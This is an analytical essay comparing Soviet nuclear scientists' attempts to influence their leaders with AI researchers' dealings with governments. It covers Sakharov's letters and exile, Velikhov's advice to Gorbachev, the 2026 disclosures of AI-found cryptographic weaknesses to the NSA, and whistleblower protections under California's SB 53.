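Adamsky and Sakharov could offer reassurance. The weapons laboratories were natural opponents of a test ban, but these two laboratory theorists recommended one that would let the weapons programme continue. Their support may have made it easier for Khrushchev to accept an offer he had refused before, or to accept it that summer instead of later. The evidence comes mainly from the two men's recollections, and the treaty might well have happened without their support.

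The treaty ended atmospheric testing, Sakharov's main concern, by the three countries that signed it in Moscow. It did not slow the arms race much, since the Soviet Union went on to conduct hundreds of underground tests.

### Sakharov's 1967 letter on missile defence

By 1967 the Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. President Johnson proposed that both countries limit such defences. The Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, resisted when they met in New Jersey that June, arguing that defensive weapons were not the problem.

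On 21 July Sakharov sent the party leadership a secret letter urging it to accept the American offer. He argued that an attacker could overwhelm a missile defence with extra warheads and decoys for much less than the defence cost. Building one would therefore speed up the arms race and might tempt a leader into believing that his country could survive a nuclear war. Sakharov also asked to publish an article on the subject in a Soviet newspaper, but the leadership refused.

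The Soviet government later adopted Sakharov's position, agreeing to talks in 1968 and signing a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972. But the Moscow system was expensive and worked poorly, and American officials and other Soviet scientists were making the same argument, so his letter was at most one influence among several. The letter's clearest effect was on Sakharov himself. Gorelik treats the refusal as a turning point, and less than a year later Sakharov made his views public.

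### What helped a warning

High rank gave a scientist access to the leader but little else. Kurchatov, the programme's most senior scientist, met Khrushchev in person in 1958 but failed to change his decision. Adamsky was far more junior and probably never spoke to Khrushchev about the test ban, yet his proposal has the best claim to success.

Internal warnings had a better chance when a minister was willing to pass them on. Sakharov dealt with the same minister, Slavsky, and the same leader, Khrushchev, in both 1962 and 1963. In 1962 Slavsky opposed him, and going over Slavsky's head to Khrushchev did not work. In 1963 Slavsky passed his proposal on. But a minister's help was not enough by itself, since Malyshev had forwarded the 1954 paper and the leadership still did not publish it.

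Whether the request suited what the leaders already wanted seems to have mattered most. By the summer of 1963 Khrushchev wanted an agreement, and Adamsky's proposal let him have one without inspectors and without ending weapons development. In 1958 and 1961 he wanted to test, and the scientists asked him not to. This makes it harder to credit the one apparent success to Adamsky's proposal, because Khrushchev might have reached an agreement without it. The leader's receptiveness mattered too, but Khrushchev was in power for four of the six warnings, so these cases provide little evidence of how much.

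| Year | Request | Route | Decision | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Publish a warning and call for a ban on nuclear weapons | Malyshev, to the party leadership | Not published | None visible |
| 1958 | Call off new tests | Kurchatov, in person | Tests resumed | None |
| 1961 | Keep the pause in testing | Sakharov, by note | Tests resumed | None |
| 1962 | Cancel one of two similar tests | Sakharov, to Slavsky and then Khrushchev | Test went ahead | None |
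| 1963 | Ban all tests except underground ones | Slavsky, to the leadership | Treaty signed in August | Some, perhaps on timing |
| 1967 | Limit missile defences and allow an article | Sakharov, by letter | Refused; treaty in 1972 | Little |

### The cryptography warnings of 2026

The closest current case involves cryptography, which protects bank logins, military messages and much else by relying on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms that its researchers had found using Claude. Neither affected any system in use. Later findings did affect such systems, and the companies took those to the government privately.

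Those private conversations began in the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

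The government responded publicly on 2 December with a joint statement from the NSA and two other federal bodies. It said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, new methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told them to find and remove several older methods, including some that websites widely use.

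The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). This sounded more alarming than the joint statement. The two descriptions are compatible if the danger is serious but some way off. The government did not explain the difference. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, said such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

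### What each side has confirmed

The companies and the government have both confirmed that the companies found weaknesses and told the government. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies had consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when", restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods. They did not name the affected algorithms. The White House promoted the statement alongside one of its own. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes this as part of a coordinated effort to calm fears.

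The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, first reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. Neither side has confirmed the request. According to Faisal's summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the agency also wanted the companies to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. VandeHei reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

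A Reuters report published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), goes further, citing two unnamed sources who say that all three companies paused work. Google's work nearly stopped in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred it to the joint statement, which does not mention a pause. Three news organizations have now reported the request, but they may share some sources.

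The same two sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering three further measures:

- security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work
- a first look for the NSA at any significant code-breaking result
- limits on what commercial users of AI models can do to find weaknesses in cryptography

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's Sam Altman did not confirm any of the measures, but said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work was done and "who sees what when".

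### How one warning led to both action and control

The companies got much of what they asked for. They say they urged the government to move "responsibly and quickly", and the public warning came sooner than they had expected. VandeHei reports that all three companies welcomed it. As in 1963, the request suited a policy the government already had, since Trump had signed an executive order in June to speed up the switch to post-quantum cryptography. But officials cited the companies' discoveries when they issued the December warning, so the findings very probably affected its timing and urgency.

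The companies' warning also gave the American government a reason to control the people who had made it. Khrushchev dismissed Sakharov's objections and let him go back to work, whereas American officials believed the companies and then reportedly asked them to stop the research behind the findings. If the NSA adopts the proposed rules, researchers who report a dangerous result could need the government's permission to continue studying it.

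One of Reuters' sources said that the government could classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and forbid them to read it. Soghoian (2026), an independent security expert and critic of the NSA's plans, writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, those who know the details have already promised to keep them secret and risk losing access to information if they speak.

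The case for the controls is reasonable. Publishing a method of attack before banks, hospitals and armies have replaced their systems could do great harm, and some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work from the companies. The argument against them is that foreign laboratories will continue the same research. One source told Reuters that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those figures apply to cryptography, the pause has used up almost two-thirds of the lead. In their joint statement, the companies made a similar point, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

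The episode also suggests that the government has more say over AI models than its published rules imply. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He says this is "like a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, officials might have learned of the cryptographic findings anyway, and reporting them early at least let the companies help decide what the public heard.

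However, the companies warned the government, and nothing public shows how much say their researchers had in that decision. A researcher whose managers preferred to keep quiet would need another way to warn officials.

### Internal reporting under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for AI researchers who report dangers. It protects employees of frontier AI developers who report to a manager with authority over them, a colleague with the power to investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

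SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation, and brief its officers and directors on reports every quarter. Sakharov had nothing like this in 1962, when he had to find Khrushchev by telephone. The law guarantees that someone senior will hear about a concern, but the company can still reject it.

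The protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who works only on making models more capable may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law does protect other employees who report suspected violations of the law. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

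SB 53's definition also leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". An Anthropic employee could use the law to report that the company was hiding a dangerous model, but would have a much weaker claim after objecting to a lawful military use of Claude, which is closer to what the Soviet scientists objected to.

### Reporting on classified work

Different rules apply to secret work. Federal law protects employees of defence contractors who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial danger to public health or safety connected with a contract. They can report to a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, an inspector general (who investigates wrongdoing inside a government agency) or a member of Congress, but they must keep classified details within authorized channels. Separate provisions cover contractors who work for intelligence agencies, such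 as the engineers Anthropic has reportedly placed inside the NSA.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 sets out a route to Congress for intelligence employees and contractors. They take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency or the director of national intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not pass it on, the person can approach the committees directly, but must first give notice and follow official instructions for contacting them securely.

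This route, too, can depend on a willing official. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about a phone call between Trump and Ukraine's president. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it after the Justice Department advised that it did not meet the legal definition of urgent. Congress received it in late September, only after Atkinson told the committees it existed. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

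Agencies are not allowed to withdraw a security clearance to punish someone for a lawful report. A person who believes this has happened can appeal within the agency and then ask a panel of inspectors general to review the case. The panel can recommend restoring the clearance, but the head of the agency makes the final decision. In the meantime, the researcher may be unable to work.

The 1998 act also excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters" from its definition of an urgent concern. A researcher on a secret AI project could use the act to report that officials were breaking the law or lying to Congress. Sakharov's 1961 note would not have qualified as an urgent concern, because it argued that a lawful series of tests was a mistake.

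## How much depended on who was in power?

Khrushchev received most of the scientists' internal warnings, so comparing him with other Soviet leaders gives a better idea of how much the person in charge mattered.

Soviet leaders' treatment of Sakharov did not always match their response to his advice. Khrushchev gave him a medal but rejected his advice on testing. Brezhnev's government signed the kind of treaty limiting missile defences that Sakharov had asked for, then sent him into exile eight years later.

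| Leader | Advice | What happened to the adviser | What the leader did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalin | Kapitsa: give scientists more authority over the bomb project | Lost his institute, but stayed free | Kept Beria in charge |
| Malenkov | Kurchatov and others: warn the public about nuclear war | No known penalty | Voiced a similar view, then dropped it |
| Khrushchev | Sakharov: stop atmospheric tests | Public rebuke, then a medal | Refused in 1961 and 1962, signed a partial ban in 1963 |
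| Brezhnev | Sakharov: limit missile defences | Lost secret work in 1968, exile from 1980 | Signed a treaty in 1972 |
| Gorbachev | Sakharov: stop linking missile cuts to missile defence | Returned from exile two months before giving the advice | Adopted part of it within two weeks |

Stalin was the least tolerant of the five, although he refused to let Beria arrest Kapitsa. Almost nobody dared to advise him on what to do with nuclear weapons, so his record offers little evidence of whether anyone could have persuaded him. Malenkov's brief agreement with the scientists about nuclear war shows that a sympathetic leader is of little use to an adviser if the leader cannot win his colleagues' support.

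Brezhnev's government was more open to advice than its treatment of Sakharov suggests. *Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, studies how international networks of scientists and peace activists influenced Soviet security policy. According to Abrams's (2001) review, the book traces how a growing understanding that missile defences could speed up the arms race led to the 1972 treaty. Soviet members of these networks usually held official posts and kept their disagreements private. Sakharov had made much the same argument about missile defences in his secret letter of 1967 and kept his job, which he lost only after he made his views public.

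### Velikhov's route to Gorbachev

Evgeny Velikhov, the plasma physicist who advised Gorbachev on arms control, had been friends with Gorbachev since they were students at Moscow State University, according to *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025). Partly because he also worked on powerful lasers, Velikhov became an adviser on advanced weapons to the party's Central Committee. Around 1980 he took part in its review of a Soviet plan to put missile interceptors into orbit. The leadership rejected the plan as too expensive and too easy to attack.

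In March 1983 President Reagan announced a similar American programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars. Velikhov responded by organizing the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. His deputy, Roald Sagdeev, directed the Soviet Space Research Institute and later took over as the committee's chairman. Sagdeev led several studies which recommended that the Soviet government develop much cheaper ways of defeating the American programme instead of copying it, as von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recount in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*.

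The Committee was part of the official Academy of Sciences, and its public appeals against missile defence suited Andropov, who was also denouncing Reagan's plan. The state had similarly given Sakharov a platform in 1958 because his figures on fallout embarrassed the Americans. But the Committee's studies also gave Soviet leaders reasons to turn down their own weapons industry, which hoped to build space weapons too.

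Members of the Federation of American Scientists, a small disarmament group, flew to Moscow in November 1983 to meet the Committee. They hoped their hosts had influence but did not know whether they did, and they had never heard of Gorbachev, as the Federation's chairman at the time recalls in *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019). In December 1984 Velikhov accompanied Gorbachev on a visit to London. Three months later Velikhov, who already had a committee and a set of finished studies, also had a friend leading the Soviet Union.

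### The test moratorium and the American seismometers

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. It is hard to say how much of the idea came from scientists. Abrams gives part of the credit to activist groups and none to the Soviet defence and foreign ministries, but he had helped lead one of those groups, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Khrushchev's 1958 pause in testing was also an obvious precedent.

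The scientists' part in monitoring the moratorium is clearer. The Reagan administration refused to join it, and officials suggested that the Soviet Union might be cheating with small underground explosions. Opponents of a test ban argued that the Soviets could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern, or hide it in the shaking from an earthquake. In October 1985 Velikhov suggested to Frank von Hippel, the federation's former chairman, that outsiders might come and check for tests.

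At a workshop in Moscow the following May, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed seismic stations near the main test sites in both countries. Velikhov consulted colleagues and sought government approval over a weekend, then signed an agreement. The Americans raised $1 million from private foundations. Their seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986 and were soon taking measurements about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site.

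Their method used higher frequencies, where a small explosion can stand out during a distant earthquake because the earthquake's signal is strongest at low frequencies. In September 1979, Norwegian instruments had recorded an earthquake and a Soviet test of about half a kiloton at almost the same time. The earthquake hid the test between 1.2 and 3.2 vibrations per second, but the test was easy to see between 3.2 and 5.2. Von Hippel explained this to Gorbachev at a meeting in July 1986, and *Pravda* covered the meeting on its front page the next day.

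The seismologists arrived before the politicians had settled whether to let them in. When Gorbachev asked the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, about the project, hardliners strongly opposed letting foreigners monitor Soviet nuclear activity. Afterwards Gorbachev suggested to Velikhov that they not go ahead, and Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there."

That story comes from von Hippel and Kurokawa, who got it from Velikhov, and it makes him look good. But other accounts also mention strong opposition in the Politburo, and the seismologists did stay. If the story is roughly right, Velikhov saved a project that Gorbachev was ready to abandon, which is better evidence of leverage than a leader accepting advice he already liked. Velikhov's success also depended heavily on Gorbachev's goodwill. Under Stalin, an adviser who let foreigners near a nuclear test site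 without Stalin's firm approval would have risked his life.

### Missile defence and Sakharov's advice

Velikhov had less immediate success in separating arms control from missile defence. In 1985 he urged Gorbachev to answer Reagan's programme with an "asymmetrical" response instead of building a Soviet version, according to Physics Today's *How Gorbachev and Velikhov slowed the nuclear arms race* (2009), which summarizes an article by David Hoffman. He reasoned, as Sakharov had in his 1967 letter, that a missile shield costs far more to build than to defeat. Gorbachev accepted this and said that a system to counter the American one would cost a tenth as much.

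Yet Gorbachev treated the American programme as a reason to refuse a deal. When he met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, they agreed on the goal of nuclear disarmament, but Gorbachev insisted that Reagan first promise to stay within the 1972 missile defence treaty for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement. If the Soviet Union could defeat the American defences cheaply, it had little reason to give up missile cuts to stop them.

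Sakharov argued this publicly in February 1987, two months after he returned from exile, at an international scientists' forum that Velikhov and von Hippel had organized in Moscow. He predicted that the American system would collapse because of its cost and technical problems, and called it a "Maginot Line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. He said the Soviet Union should therefore stop demanding limits on the system and accept deep cuts in missiles. Some Soviet nuclear strategists at the meeting criticized him heavily. Von Hippel then presented Sakharov's recommendations to Gorbachev in a speech at the Kremlin.

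On 26 February, less than two weeks after the forum opened, the Politburo decided to negotiate separately over medium-range missiles in Europe. That December, Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated about 2,700 missiles.

The timing makes Sakharov's influence look larger than it probably was. Velikhov and Sagdeev had already given Gorbachev the same arguments in private. The day before the Politburo met, Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a memo that also called for separate talks, mainly because of public opinion in Europe and the United States. The idea of a separate agreement on these missiles had appeared in the joint statement from Gorbachev's first meeting with Reagan, in November 1985. The Politburo also adopted only part of Sakharov's proposal, and the Soviet government kept linking cuts in long-range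 missiles to missile defence until September 1989.

Sakharov probably helped settle an argument that others had started. Gorbachev wrote in *Perestroika* that his discussions with the forum's participants had made a great impression on him and that he had talked the results over with the Politburo before the decision. He was writing partly for foreign readers, so he had reason to flatter them. But von Hippel and colleagues make a plausible case that a public argument nobody could effectively rebut helped persuade the Politburo. Hardliners could not easily dismiss Sakharov as ignorant about weapons, because he had helped design the hydrogen bomb.

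Gorbachev's tolerance also had limits. The KGB bugged Sakharov's apartment and sent Gorbachev a transcript of what Sakharov had told von Hippel and another American, Jeremy Stone, three days before he spoke at the forum. Someone, perhaps Gorbachev, underlined facts in the transcript about the balance of nuclear forces. In January 1988, Sakharov met Gorbachev and brought a list of political prisoners he wanted freed. Gorbachev answered that they could not go too quickly, but had an aide take the list. A year later, Sakharov said that most prisoners of conscience were free.

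The scientists did not control the whole Soviet response to Star Wars. Podvig (2013), drawing on official Soviet documents, describes a process that involved the military, the defence industry and the political leadership. In May 1987, three months after Sakharov's speech, the Soviet Union launched a mock-up of an orbital laser station, which failed to reach orbit. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig finds from the same documents that Reagan's programme was not decisive in advancing the arms control talks, contrary to the popular view that it forced Gorbachev to negotiate.

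### Few openings, large effects

In *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995), Evangelista argues that a centralized state can be surprisingly open to persuasion on security policy. Political scientists in the 1970s had assumed that independent-minded scientists would have influence mainly in democracies and on less sensitive subjects. A centralized state offers advisers few openings, because only the people at the top can change policy and they choose whom to hear. But once an adviser persuades the leader, the leader can act without first winning over a parliament, the courts or the voters.

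In *Domestic politics and norm diffusion*, Risse applies similar reasoning to the spread of "common security", the idea that neither side in the Cold War could be safe unless both were. An international commission published a report on it in 1982, and Gorbachev had adopted the idea by February 1986. In West Germany, where parties and social groups had to reach a consensus, adoption took about ten years. In the United States, common security remained a minority view.

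The seismic stations in Kazakhstan allow a closer comparison because the same project affected both superpowers. In the Soviet Union, the project needed only a weekend's consultation and a leader who did not stop it. In Washington, a congressman displayed the first recordings in the House of Representatives in August 1986, and the House voted to halt American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union did the same. The Reagan administration and its allies in Congress defeated the measure, and a halt did not become law for another six years.

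The United States took longer to decide to halt nuclear testing, but its halt lasted longer than the Soviet one. Gorbachev allowed Soviet testing to resume in February 1987, after about 18 months, because the United States had not joined him. The American law of October 1992 allowed up to 15 more tests to check the safety and reliability of warheads, but the Clinton administration decided it did not need them. As of July 2026, the United States had not broken its halt.

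Gorbachev's reforms meant that after 1989 the Soviet Union had contested elections, a livelier press and a parliament that argued. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, finds that supporters of disarmament became freer to promote their policies but less able to get the government to carry them out. One explanation, from Gorbachev's foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, is that orders from above work only when people are connected to the centre "by a unity of interests or by bonds of obedience and fear", and by then the Soviet leadership was losing both.

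Much of the evidence for the scientists' influence comes from the scientists themselves. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran took part in the events they describe, and they admired Velikhov. Evangelista also worked in Soviet archives, but he told an interviewer in 1994 that the archives contained less than one might hope, according to notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

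### Did leaders choose advisers who agreed with them?

A sceptic could accept nearly all of these facts and still doubt that the scientists persuaded anyone. On this reading, a leader decides what he wants and then promotes the people who recommend it. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, so he listened to a friend who told him he could. *Is Soviet Defense Policy Becoming Civilianized?* (Lambeth, 1990) found that civilians had seriously eroded the military's monopoly on defence policy since 1985. But civilians gained influence partly because Gorbachev needed experts who did not work for the generals.

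Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that Soviet economic decline put much more pressure on foreign policy than most scholars had assumed, and that the apparent influence of new ideas largely reflected this pressure. The more clearly economic conditions favoured one solution, the less it mattered who proposed it, because another adviser would have suggested something similar.

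The order of events counts against the simplest version of this view. Velikhov formed his opinion of space weapons around 1980 and founded his Committee two years before Gorbachev took power, so he was not tailoring his views to please a new leader. According to Risse, Gorbachev had no firm convictions on foreign policy when he took office. Economic decline also cannot easily explain why Gorbachev let foreigners monitor a test site, because the monitoring saved little money and the hardliners who objected were living through the same decline.

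Still, the sceptic is right that the scientists' access depended on who was leader. The Committee's studies had little effect under Andropov and Chernenko, and became important when Velikhov's friend Gorbachev took power. Even Risse, who thinks ideas mattered a great deal, says that a reform-minded leader had to gain power first. Gorbachev's outlook and friendships seem to explain why these scientists got a hearing. Their persuasion better explains particular choices, such as admitting the seismologists and answering Star Wars cheaply. If someone else had become leader in March 1985, Velikhov might have kept his connections but had little influence on policy.

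### Whose advice on AI do governments take?

The clearest recent US case of a leader changing course after hearing from an AI executive concerns chip exports. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that such limits would only help Chinese chipmakers. He met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200.

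Huang used his one opportunity very effectively, much as one would expect from Evangelista's argument. But the sceptic also has a good case, because Trump wanted a trade agreement with China, and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the July decision to a deal on rare-earth magnets. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had advised the opposite in January 2025, arguing that strict chip controls were essential to keeping America's lead. The government heard from both executives and chose the advice that fitted its trade policy.

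Anthropic's relations with the administration also show that a government can punish an adviser and still take some of the advice, as Brezhnev's government did with Sakharov. In October 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, published an essay on why he was afraid of what AI might become. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was spreading alarm to get rules that would favour it. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic a few months later in their dispute over military uses of Claude. Yet in December 2026 the government issued a public warning based partly on Anthropic's cryptographic discoveries.

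China resembles the Soviet system more closely, since a few party leaders decide whose advice they hear. On 20 January 2025 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, joined a small group invited to comment on the premier's draft annual report. That April the Politburo held a study session on AI, with a lecture by Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist from Xi'an Jiaotong University. At the session, Xi Jinping called for technological self-reliance and for systems to warn of AI risks early and respond to emergencies.

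Several prominent Chinese scientists had already called for stronger safeguards, so Xi may have been following their advice. He may equally have invited an expert to explain a policy the party had already chosen. The government publishes who attended such meetings and what the leader said, but rarely what the experts recommended. Outsiders had the same problem judging the Committee of Soviet Scientists in 1983.

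The people who gained access in these American cases, and Liang in China, were company founders or chief executives. Most frontier AI researchers can reach a head of government only through someone like them, as Adamsky needed Slavsky to reach Khrushchev. A researcher's advice therefore has to be acceptable to their employer first.

State control could make this access more valuable and harder to get. If the White House ignores an American researcher today, they can still try Congress, a state legislature, a court or the press. A secret government project would remove most of those options and leave the decisions to the president and a few officials. The rare researcher with a connection like Velikhov's might then have more influence than anyone at an AI company has now, while most colleagues would have less.

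### What happens when the leader changes

Influence that depends on one leader is fragile because a friendship does not pass to the next person in office. A new leader brings in other advisers and may distrust people who were close to the old one. A successor can also easily reverse decisions that a leader made alone, since nobody else had to agree to them.

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is an example. Warnings from researchers and executives had helped put the subject on his administration's agenda, and leading companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that summer. The order made safety-test reporting compulsory, but it lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked it on the day he took office, without needing a vote in Congress.

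Britain changed course more gently. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and later that year hosted a summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test advanced models. His successor, Keir Starmer, kept the institute but in February 2025 changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Sunak organize the summit, also advised Starmer. In January 2025 Starmer's government agreed to take forward all 50 recommendations in Clifford's plan for AI, which concentrated on growth, computing power and wider use. Clifford kept his access to the prime minister, but the new government mainly wanted advice on expanding AI rather than on making it safe.

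Velikhov's career followed a similar pattern after 1991, as his influence shifted away from nuclear strategy. He persuaded Boris Yeltsin not to privatize the Kurchatov Institute, and under Vladimir Putin he became the first chairman of the Civic Chamber, an official consultative body meant to connect citizens with the government.

The agreements reached under Gorbachev outlasted his advisers' access, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the treaty on medium-range missiles in August 2019. President George W. Bush had already withdrawn it from the older 1972 missile defence treaty in 2002.

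A plan proposed two months before Gorbachev lost power outlasted several governments. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, the American physicist Thomas Neff suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet weapons physicist and deputy minister, that the Soviet Union dilute uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as fuel for power stations. Mikhailov soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads, and the fuel met roughly half the needs of American nuclear power stations. Russia earned about $17 billion, according to von Hippel and colleagues, so each new leader in Moscow had a financial reason to continue the program, whatever he thought of the scientists behind it.

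## What did public dissent achieve, and what did it cost?

Sakharov made his views public in 1968, after the Soviet leadership rejected his secret letter on missile defence. For speaking out, he lost his weapons work that year and his freedom from 1980 to 1986. His dissent had little effect on Soviet nuclear policy in that time, but it greatly changed what people in the Soviet Union and abroad knew and argued about. Almost no other senior weapons designer joined him.

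### The essay that ended his weapons work

Sakharov moved towards open dissent in stages. In early 1966 he joined Kapitsa, Tamm and other prominent people in a letter warning the party not to restore Stalin's reputation. In February 1967 he wrote to Brezhnev in defence of imprisoned dissidents. Slavsky, the nuclear weapons minister, called him a good scientist but "muddleheaded" as a politician. Sakharov was demoted and lost nearly half his pay, according to Time's *Sakharov*, which introduces and excerpts his memoirs. His letter on missile defence that July brought no known separate penalty, so the punishment for a letter could depend as much on its subject as on whether it was private.

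In 1968 Sakharov wrote an essay for a wider audience. He later said, in a summary quoted in AIP's *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence & Intellectual Freedom*, that he had wanted to alert readers to the dangers of nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, famine and dogmatic thinking. His remedy was "convergence", in which capitalism and socialism would move closer together and combine their best features. He also described Stalin's crimes, defended free debate, and explained why nuclear missiles were cheap to build and hard to stop.

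Sakharov sent the essay to Brezhnev, who did not reply, according to sakharov.space's *Civic Activity*. He also gave it to the historian Roy Medvedev, who planned to make at least a dozen carbon copies. Readers passed such typescripts from hand to hand, a practice called samizdat, or self-publishing. Both men knew that some copies might end up abroad. A Dutch newspaper published the essay on 6 July, and The New York Times printed it on 22 July. By the International Publishers Association's count, more than 18 million copies appeared around the world in 1968 and 1969.

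Sakharov was at Arzamas-16 when he heard about the Dutch publication on foreign radio. The next morning he went to his office for the last time, then flew to Moscow. Later that month Slavsky told him that party secretaries across the country were demanding action. A couple of weeks later, Khariton told him that Slavsky did not want him back. Sakharov returned to pure physics at the Lebedev Physical Institute in Moscow.

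The Soviet authorities punished less famous people more harshly over the same essay. A driver from Dushanbe, in Soviet Central Asia, mailed it to a friend, and a court sentenced him to three years in a labour camp.

### From dissident to Nobel laureate

Sakharov spent the next decade mostly on human rights. In 1970 he and two other physicists, Valery Chalidze and Andrei Tverdokhlebov, founded a committee to study the subject. That year the authorities locked the biologist Zhores Medvedev, Roy's twin brother, in a psychiatric hospital. Sakharov, several other members of the Academy of Sciences, and well-known writers protested, and the hospital released Medvedev within weeks. His release was one of the clearest successes of Sakharov's public dissent, though others shared the credit and the case had nothing to do with weapons.

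In August 1973, the Soviet press began a campaign against Sakharov at the KGB's initiative. It included a letter from 40 members of the Academy, who accused him of discrediting the honour of Soviet scientists. *About Sakharov, Dec '73* (1973), in the Soviet human rights movement's underground journal, A Chronicle of Current Events, lists Khariton among the signers. In September, the American National Academy of Sciences threatened to stop cooperating in scientific exchanges because of Sakharov's treatment (FAS, 1973). The press campaign soon died down. Other Western protests arrived at about the same time, but the American scientists could withhold exchanges that the Soviet government valued.

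Sakharov won the Nobel Peace Prize on 9 October 1975. Two weeks later, 72 members of the Academy signed a declaration against the award. The authorities refused to let him travel to Oslo because he knew "extremely important state and military secrets", according to *Sakharov's Friends & Foes, Dec '75* (A Chronicle of Current Events, 1975). He had been out of secret work for seven years. His wife, Yelena Bonner, accepted the prize and read his lecture, which named 126 political prisoners. Sakharov spent the day of the ceremony outside a courtroom in Vilnius, where his friend Sergei Kovalyov was on trial.

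### Exile in Gorky

The government took much harsher action after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Sakharov told Western reporters that the troops should leave and the Olympic Committee should refuse to hold the 1980 games in Moscow if they stayed. On 22 January police stopped the Academy car taking him to work. Officials read him a decree stripping him of his awards and told him he would have to live in Gorky, an industrial city closed to foreigners.

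The Soviet leadership exiled Sakharov by decree without a trial, even though his actions met the criteria for treason and anti-Soviet agitation according to a draft decree in Bukovsky Archive's *8 January 1980* (2017). Sakharov kept asking for an open trial, which would have given him a platform and forced the state to produce evidence.

Police guarded Sakharov's door in Gorky day and night, and a device jammed foreign radio inside the flat. He had no telephone and could not leave the city or meet foreigners. Bonner was free to travel at first and carried his statements to Moscow, but in 1984 a court exiled her to Gorky too. Sakharov went on hunger strike that year and the next to get her permission for medical treatment abroad, and hospital staff force-fed him. The authorities eventually gave in, and Bonner had heart surgery in the United States.

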